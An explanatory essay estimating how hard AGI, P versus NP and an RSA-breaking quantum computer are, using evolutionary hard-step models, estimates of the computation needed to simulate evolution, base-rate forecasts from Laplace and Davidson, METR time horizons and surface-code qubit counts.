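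Engineers can skip most of these because they have electricity and silicon chips, so they don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell. The difficulty of AI depends on how many hard steps lie between the first brains and ours, and under the model there were probably few. If there were five hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about half a per cent.

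That still leaves room for one hard step near the end, and it could be the one AI researchers most need to repeat. An earlier hard step could also be hidden. For example, the first nervous systems might have had some rare property that only later allowed brains to grow much larger.

### Waiting for oxygen

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue that people appeared late because conditions on Earth couldn't support them earlier.

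Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so people couldn't have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. An open fire needs even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. Complex cells and animals need far less than people do, but for roughly the first half of Earth's history there was too little even for them. Geologists can therefore give several reasons why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, although Carter had written that it was hard to think of one.

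People who believe in hard steps also point out that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that earlier examples may have died out without trace, or that the first species to succeed may have left no room for others. For example, over a billion years ago the ancestors of green plants took in a bacterium that could photosynthesise. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about a hundred million years ago. Only three species of *Paulinella* are known today. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

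In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the changes might have been waiting for the right conditions. But he thinks Mills and colleagues have no explanation for why the changes are fairly evenly spaced, or why the time left for life on Earth is about as long as the gaps between them. He thinks these facts would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. He adds that we see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, so something on the way to that stage must be very unlikely.

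The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. The gaps between the five candidates differ only by a factor of two or three. Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. If five of them happened at random times, the longest gap would typically be about ten times the shortest. The real gaps are therefore more even than the model predicts, perhaps partly because people chose the candidates after seeing the dates.

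Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the model, but they suggest testing it by looking at the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If many Earth-like planets have plenty of oxygen, the early steps can't have been so hard.

The dispute matters less for AI than for astronomy. If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution took about 400 million years to get from the first breathable atmosphere to human brains, and most of the earlier delay was due to chemistry that engineers can ignore. If Carter was right, most of the hard steps probably came before brains existed. Neither account rules out a single very difficult step between apes and humans.

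### Octopuses and crows

Other clever animals provide evidence about how hard it is for brains in particular to evolve. Our own ancestors had to evolve whatever intelligence requires for us to exist, but our existence did not depend on octopuses evolving it too.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems of their own, and they can remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have a sense of number.

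Evolution produced learning, memory and tool use several times, starting from something like a worm. If that had required extraordinary luck, we would expect to find these abilities only in our own line. Shulman and Bostrom count this as significant evidence that getting from a worm-like animal to these abilities is not extremely difficult.

The separate evolution of intelligence in these animals is evidence only about the steps that came after neurons, though. The animals all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. Eyes evolved separately in many lines of animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins from a shared ancestor. Intelligence may likewise depend on a shared inheritance that we haven't recognised and that was very unlikely to arise.

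A crow's brain might also be a dead end on the way to general intelligence, as chess programs were. No other living species has reached our level of intelligence, which could mean that the last stretch is hard, or that the first species to get there prevents others from following. Neanderthals came close, and our ancestors may have helped drive them to extinction.

Mills and colleagues note that anthropologists have struggled to find any single ability behind human technology that is unique to people. Other animals also use tools, communicate and pass learning from one generation to the next, at least to some degree. This makes a large, sudden evolutionary change in the human lineage less likely, but a difference of degree can still be hard to engineer.

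### The cost of running evolution again

If luck played little part in the evolution of human intelligence, engineers could in principle get human-level intelligence by simulating evolution on a computer, without understanding intelligence. Several people have estimated how many arithmetic operations this would take.

Shulman and Bostrom start with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have about 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron for a second takes between about one operation, in models that treat many neurons as a group, and about 10¹⁰, in the most detailed models. Simulating all these neurons for a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, would therefore take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

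According to their paper, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in a year. The lower figure seems to be a slip, since the numbers they start from give 10³⁴.

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when the computation needed for transformative AI will become affordable. She defines transformative AI as software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, she treats the brain as a "proof of concept" and uses six biological comparisons to estimate the computation. For the largest, the evolution anchor, she assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a brain about as powerful as a nematode worm's, which she puts at 10⁴ operations per second. Over a billion years, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹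 operations. She gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

Her total is close to the one given by the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, although she counted worms and they counted insects. Most of the difference between 10⁴¹ and 10⁵¹ comes from assumptions about how much detail is needed to simulate each neuron.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a computer reproducing evolution would have to simulate animals' environment as well as their brains. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects this and other criticisms. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would bring the total to about 10⁶⁰ operations, while a simple environment would add little.

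Ahuja and Schmidt also discuss a method that avoids counting animals. The researcher Ege Erdil started from all the energy the Earth receives from the sun and calculated how much computing it could power at the theoretical limit of efficiency. He got 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations |
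|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, converted as efficiently as a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Worm-sized brains over a billion years | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, from their inputs | Mostly insect neurons over a billion years | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | Sunlight, converted at the theoretical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Whole-Earth simulation | Every molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times as large. A computer that finished that training run in three months would need about 50 trillion years to repeat evolution.

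### A bound on one route

These figures, including the 200 trillion training runs, estimate the computation needed by one very wasteful method, and AGI may not require that much. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, and most of that has little to do with intelligence. Much selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems, for example. Engineers could select directly for solving problems and stop testing mutations that always kill. Shulman and Bostrom write that such savings might reduce the computation by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. Applied to Cotra's figure, these reductions could leave anything from two billion of today's largest training runs to a few hours of computation on a laptop.

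Language models also get some of the results of evolution without repeating it, because they learn from text by people whose brains had already evolved. Another of Cotra's comparisons uses the computation that one person's brain performs while they grow up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, that is about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. The largest training run has already used about 500 times as much. But this figure leaves out much of what engineers would have to discover, because a newborn brain starts with a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

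The figure of 10⁴¹ is unreliable even as an upper limit, because it is correct only if evolution would succeed again on the first attempt. Erdil's allowance for luck raises the total by up to six orders of magnitude. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could repeat evolution enough times to expect it to produce intelligence.

Enough computation wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Researchers would still have to decide what world the simulated animals live in and how to recognise the clever ones, and nobody can measure the difficulty of that research in operations. A better idea could also make the calculation unnecessary.

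The other two problems also have approaches that rely on huge amounts of computation. With the best published methods, ordinary computers could factor the RSA-2048 number in very roughly 10³⁴ operations. That puts an upper limit on the computation needed to break the encryption, but it has no bearing on how hard it is to build a quantum computer. For P versus NP, a computer could check every possible string of symbols, shortest first, until it found a proof. If a proof exists, this would eventually work, but nobody knows how long the shortest one is, so the amount of computation can't be estimated.

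## How long comparable problems have taken

One can also estimate a problem's difficulty without knowing how to solve it, by looking at how long similar problems took. This gives a base rate, which is how often or how fast people have solved problems of that kind.

One can measure how hard a research problem is by a base rate, the share of similar open problems that researchers solve each year. If they solve about 1% a year, such a problem stays open for 100 years on average. If they solve 0.1%, it stays open for 1,000 years on average and is ten times as hard by this measure. Neither AGI nor P versus NP has a rate of its own, because every attempt to solve them has failed so far.

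### From sunrises to AGI

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before the first day. Under these assumptions, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success on the next trial, after *S* successes in *T* trials, as (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2). This is the success rate we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

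If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, seventy years without success give AGI a 1/72 chance of arriving in the next year. The chance of failure is 71/72 in the first year, 72/73 in the second, and so on up to 94/95 in the 24th. The product of these fractions is 71/95, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24/95, or about 25%.

The same rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten, because the only evidence it uses against AGI arriving is that it hasn't arrived so far. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that the high starting estimate inflates the later ones.

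The answer also depends on the length of each trial. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first ten years is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) remove this dependence in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. In their version, if a problem has been open for *T* years, the chance that it stays open for another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*), whatever the unit of time. AGI has been open for 70 years, so the chance that it stays open until 2050 is 70/94, which leaves a 26% chance of success by then. They warn that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

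### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson's 2021 model keeps Laplace's method but lets the user choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how quickly failures change that chance. The user also chooses a start date and what counts as a trial. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

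*v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*).

One can read this as starting with an imaginary record of *v* successes in *v*/*f* trials, then adding each real failure. Laplace's rule starts with one success in two trials, and Davidson's central choice for AGI (*v* = 1, *f* = 1/300) starts with one in 300.

A larger *v* means more confidence in the starting figure, *f*. If *f* is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 with *v* = 1, to 1/600 with *v* = 0.1, and to 1/105 with *v* = 10. Davidson found the fall to 1/150 the most sensible and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

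Seventy years without AGI since 1956 reduce the yearly chance of achieving it from 1/300 to 1/370. The chance of failing in all of the next 24 years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 392/393, which cancels to 369/393. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 24/393, or about 6%, a quarter of Laplace's figure.

In this model, researchers' seventy years of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence that it must be far away, although people sometimes argue otherwise. Anyone who started with *f* = 1/300 would have given seventy years of failure an 81% probability, so the failure should change their estimate very little. People who expected quick success have to revise their estimates much more. A forecaster who started with Laplace's 50% has to come down to 1/72.

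### The same method for three problems

Counting P versus NP from 1971 gives 55 failures. With the same *f* and *v*, the chance of a solution is 1/355 per year and 24/378 by 2050, also about 6%. For a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, the count could start in 1994, when Shor published his method, which gives 32 failures and a chance of about 7% by 2050.

The table gives the chance of success by 2050 for other values of *f*, with *v* = 1.

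| First-trial probability | AGI, from 1956 | P versus NP, from 1971 | Quantum computer, from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 25% | 30% | 42% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

Except in the row for Laplace's rule, the three problems have similar figures for any given value of *f*. The small differences come entirely from the problems' ages. Dating P versus NP from Gödel's 1956 letter instead makes its figures identical to those for AGI. Ranking the problems by base rates therefore requires either a reason to give them different values of *f* or a better measure of effort than years.

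### Which problems are comparable?

Davidson chose *f* for AGI using four reference classes, or groups of cases that AGI might resemble. He thought the most informative class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The eleven successful examples he listed took a median of 75 years to complete. His optimistic estimate from this class was *f* = 1/50, which gives AGI an even chance of being built within about fifty years of work.

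A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed and those that are still trying. Fusion power, for example, can't appear on the list until it succeeds, however long engineers work on it. Davidson tried to correct for this by lowering his estimate to 1/300, or a 25% chance within a century. The correction is partly a guess, since he had no comparable list of failures. It is also hard to judge which technologies are "feasible", because people often find out only when somebody builds one.

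Davidson used two of his other classes to set upper limits on *f*. The first covers developments that transformed work and society. He assumed history contains two, which puts *f* below about 1/130. The second covers technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If ten of these would each transform the world and each had a high yearly chance of being built, we should expect several such transformations every few decades. He thought this implausible and set the limit at 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions.

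His last class was notable mathematical conjectures, with *f* at about 1/170. It had the best data, but he considered it the least informative because proving a conjecture is so unlike building AGI.

He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and thought anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8% at the lower of those limits and 17% at the upper. This is the reference-class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different rates, and no rule determines which one to use. A narrow class may closely resemble the case but contain too few examples to give a rate, while a broad class has plenty of examples that have little to do with the case.

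The obvious reference class for P versus NP is mathematical conjectures. With *f* = 1/170, its chance of being solved by 2050 is about 10%, compared with 6% for AGI at 1/300, so P versus NP now looks somewhat easier. But this ranking compares a rate from a list of conjectures with one from a list of technologies and a rough correction for failures. Putting both problems in a single class of hard computing problems would be fairer. Davidson mentioned such a class to illustrate his method, but he made up the numbers. Gray's twelve goals are real, but a list that short, chosen by one man, can't provide a reliable rate.

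### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because each year counts as one trial, even though far more people work on AI now than in 1957. Davidson therefore also counted researcher-years, each equal to one person's work for a year.

In this version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total AI research done so far. Davidson used percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required. If AGI could need anything from 10,000 to 10 million researcher-years, doubling the total from 10,000 to 20,000 is as likely to succeed as doubling it from 1 million to 2 million.

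He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, since the effective number of researchers in the US grew at about that rate from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in published papers. At these rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. Seventy years of AI count as about 175 normal years, and the next 24 as 60. With *f* still 1/300 per normal year, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 60/(299 + 175 + 60), or about 11%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future attempts, but the future attempts have a larger effect here.

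If the number of people working on P versus NP has grown at the normal rate, its chance of being solved by 2050 stays at about 6%. AGI now looks almost twice as likely to arrive by then, although the starting assumption about its difficulty is the same. The difference arises because more people are starting to work on AGI, so it doesn't show that AGI requires less effort.

Davidson's other measure was computation, with each trial defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system, starting from what one dollar could buy in 1956. To compare computation with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given score in image recognition 44-fold over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. He estimated that total AI research had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated five doublings of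 computation as about equal to one doubling of research.

With *f* = 1/300 per normal year, this gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. The calendar-year version gave 4%.

AI companies have since gone through these trials very quickly. With the fall in prices that Davidson expected, his $100 million scenario implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest published estimate for a training run is already about 5 × 10²⁶. Updating his calculation therefore means counting more than ten further doublings of computation as failed trials, unless one of the resulting systems already counts as AGI. Measuring trials by computation would make little sense for P versus NP, because mathematicians looked for a proof for decades without large computers.

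### Davidson's forecasts of 2021

The three ways of counting gave Davidson these chances of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central figure for computation is as high as 15% mostly because Davidson gave half the weight to a late start date. He reasoned that serious attempts might have been possible only once computers comparable to a brain became affordable, around 2000. Counting from then excludes most of the failures.

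He gave each of the three ways of counting 30% of the weight and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He calculated that if AGI had not appeared by the end of 2025, his forecast for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

Davidson described many of the inputs as highly subjective. His model deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, and he meant its result as a starting point for people who would then consider that evidence. The forecasts reflect his views in 2021, before the systems of 2026 existed.

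### How long mathematicians take

Mathematical conjectures provide better data because the dates when they were posed and when they were proved or disproved are usually known. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) uses Wikipedia's list of conjectures. It includes 144 with usable dates, of which 60 had been resolved and 84 were still open.

The simplest curve that fitted the data was exponential, with a rate of 0.01 a year. Each open conjecture then has about a 1% chance of being resolved each year, whatever its age, and the average wait is 100 years. At that rate, P versus NP has a 21% chance of being solved by 2050.

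However, three other kinds of curve fitted about as well, and the data had more serious problems. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so about half of them were less than 35 years old. None of those could yet have taken longer than that to solve, which makes conjectures look quicker to solve than they are. The growing number of mathematicians may also have changed the rate at which conjectures were solved. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that took a few years to a few decades to solve, probably because problems solved quickly rarely become famous.

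Hisano and Sornette found the data too limited and the conditions too changeable to draw a meaningful conclusion. They published the work in a journal a year later as *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

Davidson's figure of 1/170 comes from AI Impacts and a similar list. Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that AI Impacts used a method that doesn't discard unsolved problems. For each age, it compares the number of conjectures solved at that age with the number still open when they reached it. A conjecture that has been open for forty years counts as unsolved at every age up to forty and then leaves the calculation. On the resulting curve, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years. At a constant rate, this gives P versus NP a 13% chance of being solved by 2050.

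Bergal warns that the sample consists of conjectures people remember. People may be more likely to remember especially hard problems, which would make the typical wait look too long, and old conjectures that somebody solved, which would make it look too short. The missing easy problems matter less for P versus NP, because it has already been open for 55 years and is as famous as any problem on the list.

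The best check would be to predict how many problems will be solved, then count the solutions later. Sempere (2023) set up this test in *Measure is unceasing* with 206 open conjectures. Laplace's rule implied that mathematicians would solve between 6 and 16 of them within three years, and between 23 and 40 within ten, each with 90% confidence. The constant rate of 0.01 a year implies about 20 in ten years, and the half-life from AI Impacts implies about 12. A count in the early 2030s could help show which of the three methods predicts best.

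In June 2026 Nature reported that an OpenAI chatbot had solved an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős, so how quickly human mathematicians solved past problems may no longer be a good guide to how long future ones will take.

### An even chance by 2024

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They based this on how long mathematicians had taken to solve 18 other problems. Using only solved problems tends to underestimate the wait because it leaves out the ones that are taking longest.

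No solution had been found by the end of 2024. One failure doesn't refute a 50% forecast, but the omission of open problems was a good reason to doubt it from the start.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at 41%, and called the earlier estimate for that date "rather optimistic". Their own figure also seems too high. At a constant rate of 0.01 a year, a problem posed in 1971 has a 41% chance of being solved within 53 years. But by 2012 P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was about 11%. They mention an allowance for the growing number of mathematicians, but the constant rate gives 41% without one.

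In the blog post *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), Lipton and the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compare the constant rate with another line of reasoning. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the middle half, in which case its remaining life is between one third and three times its present age. P versus NP, dated from 1956, was 63 years old in 2019, so this gives a 50% chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208.

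The argument's weak point is its assumption that a person learns of the problem at a random moment. Regan learned of it in 1979, when it was eight years old by the later dating, so he should have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months at most, so by the same reasoning it was almost impossible for the problem to stay open for decades. He acknowledges that he did not hear of it at a random moment.

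The random-moment argument gives the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's rule, but for old problems it conflicts with assuming a constant yearly chance of a solution. If a conjecture has been open for 200 years, the argument gives it a 75% chance of staying open for at least another 67, while a constant 1% chance of a solution each year gives it 51%. Lipton and Regan conclude that at least one of the two approaches must be flawed.

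The rate at which conjectures are solved probably slows somewhat with age, because mathematicians tend to solve the easier ones early, and those still open after a century are mostly hard. In Davidson's model, too, each failure lowers the chance of success in the next year. But the data include only 60 solved conjectures, too few to establish how strong the effect is.

### One event or many steps

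All these methods treat success as a single event. That suits P versus NP, where mathematicians either have a proof or don't, but it suits AGI much less well because AGI requires many abilities that may arrive at different times.

Davidson's basic model also makes the first year the most promising one, which implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. To correct this, he tried dividing AGI into independent parts that researchers must all complete. Suppose there are two parts, each with a 50% chance of being completed within a century, so the chance of completing both in that time is still 25%. The chance of completing both in the first year falls from one in 300 to about one in 10,000. But after seventy years without AGI, the chance of achieving it by 2050 is about 8%, slightly higher than the 6% when AGI is treated as a single event.

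The increase comes from not knowing how far researchers have got. They may have finished one of the parts long ago, and the model only accounts for their not having finished both. If we knew that neither part was complete, the chance would be lower. Davidson held the 25% fixed because he had already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose *f*. Someone who hadn't would need to reduce it.

Partial success doesn't count in the model, however many parts AGI has. The year a program first passed the Turing test counts as a failure like any other year. With calendar years as the unit, AGI would have the same 6% chance by 2050 even if AI research had made no progress since 1956. Counting failures also requires an agreed definition of success. If Jensen Huang is right that AGI has arrived, the record ends with a success after about seventy years, close to the median for Davidson's eleven technologies.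 If success means HLMI, which includes physical work, 2026 is another failure.

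## Measuring how far each problem still has to go

A base rate treats every year without success alike, even a year in which researchers got most of the way. Measuring the remaining distance would avoid this, but requires a scale with a known end point. Quantum computing has such a scale. AI has several scales, but there is no agreement about where AGI lies on them, and P versus NP has no scale.

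### Timing people to measure machines

The best-known scale for AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. A system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

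METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. If *h* is 320 minutes and *b* is 1, the system completes 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes, half of those that take five hours and twenty minutes, and 20% of those that take 21 hours. The horizon isn't the time the machine spends working, which may be much shorter.

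In January METR (2026) published these horizons, among others:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Both the horizons and the trend depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks for this table, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A later correction to the curve-fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

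METR was also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and in June it warned that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half.

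METR added much longer tasks in November and published its new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

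### What a week-long horizon leaves out

A model with a week-long horizon fails at half of week-long tasks. If *b* is 1 and a working week is 40 hours, it succeeds at 80% of ten-hour tasks, and reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A 50% success rate is enough for someone looking for a mathematical proof, who can run the model ten times and keep whatever a proof-checking program accepts, but it is far too low for someone who needs the payroll to be right every month.

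METR's tasks also mostly have clear instructions and results a computer can check. The models did much worse on tasks in its November update that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

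Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If *b* is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

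If METR's logistic curve is fitted roughly through the midpoints of the two March ranges, it crosses 50% success at about 50 minutes. For October, it crosses 50% at about 130 minutes. But the point where it crosses 80% hardly moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% estimates are imprecise because they extend the curve well below two hours. Still, they show how the same data can suggest rapid progress or very little, depending on the success rate chosen. The agents got much better at long tasks, which they still usually fail, without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

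Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part, but not all, of the gap comes from the people METR times, who are skilled but new to the task and may take up to ten times as long as an expert who already knows the project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

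Equal proportional increases in the horizon aren't equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the four doublings of the horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within this easier range.

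The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but their doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could therefore be anywhere from about two hours and twenty minutes to over twelve hours.

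Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way the Celsius scale does for temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If he is right, subtracting today's score from the score needed doesn't measure how far there is left to go.

Nobody knows what time horizon on METR's tasks AGI would require. From a horizon of one working week, a working month is about two doublings away, a working year between five and six, and a forty-year career about eleven. None of the three bars for AGI includes a task length, so the choice between these is arbitrary. More doublings on METR's tasks also wouldn't show whether a machine could repair a boiler, which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires.

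### Scoring a list of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a scale that ends at 100%, the score at which a system counts as an AGI. The paper defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten mental abilities, each worth 10%, taken from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together.

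| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. A person who woke up each day with no memory of the previous one would struggle in most jobs, even with perfect marks in the other nine abilities. A time horizon wouldn't show this gap if the tasks all fit into one session.

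GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to AGI. The equal weights are a convention. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would have scored zero. The total also doesn't measure effort, since one new idea about memory might add ten points, or the last ten points might take longer than the first ninety. The bar is also lower than Davidson's, because a well-educated adult can't do everything the best human specialists can.

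### Counting qubits

For the quantum computer, the end point is clear and the main unit, the *physical qubit*, is easy to count. A physical qubit is one piece of hardware that stores quantum information, such as a small superconducting circuit or a single trapped atom. Even on good machines, roughly one operation in a thousand on these qubits goes wrong. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits into one *logical qubit* that almost never fails.

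The simplest way to protect an ordinary bit from errors is to keep three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. But nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading it directly would disturb it. A quantum computer instead spreads the state over a grid of qubits and repeatedly checks whether small groups of neighbours are consistent. These checks show where errors have happened without revealing the state.

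In the surface code, the best-studied version, bigger grids help only if the physical error rate is below about 1%. At an error rate of 0.1%, a common rule of thumb is that adding two rows and two columns makes the logical qubit ten times as reliable. A grid 27 qubits wide then fails about once in 10¹⁵ rounds of checking, which is roughly the reliability needed to break RSA-2048. Such a grid uses about 1,500 physical qubits, including the extra ones that do the checking.

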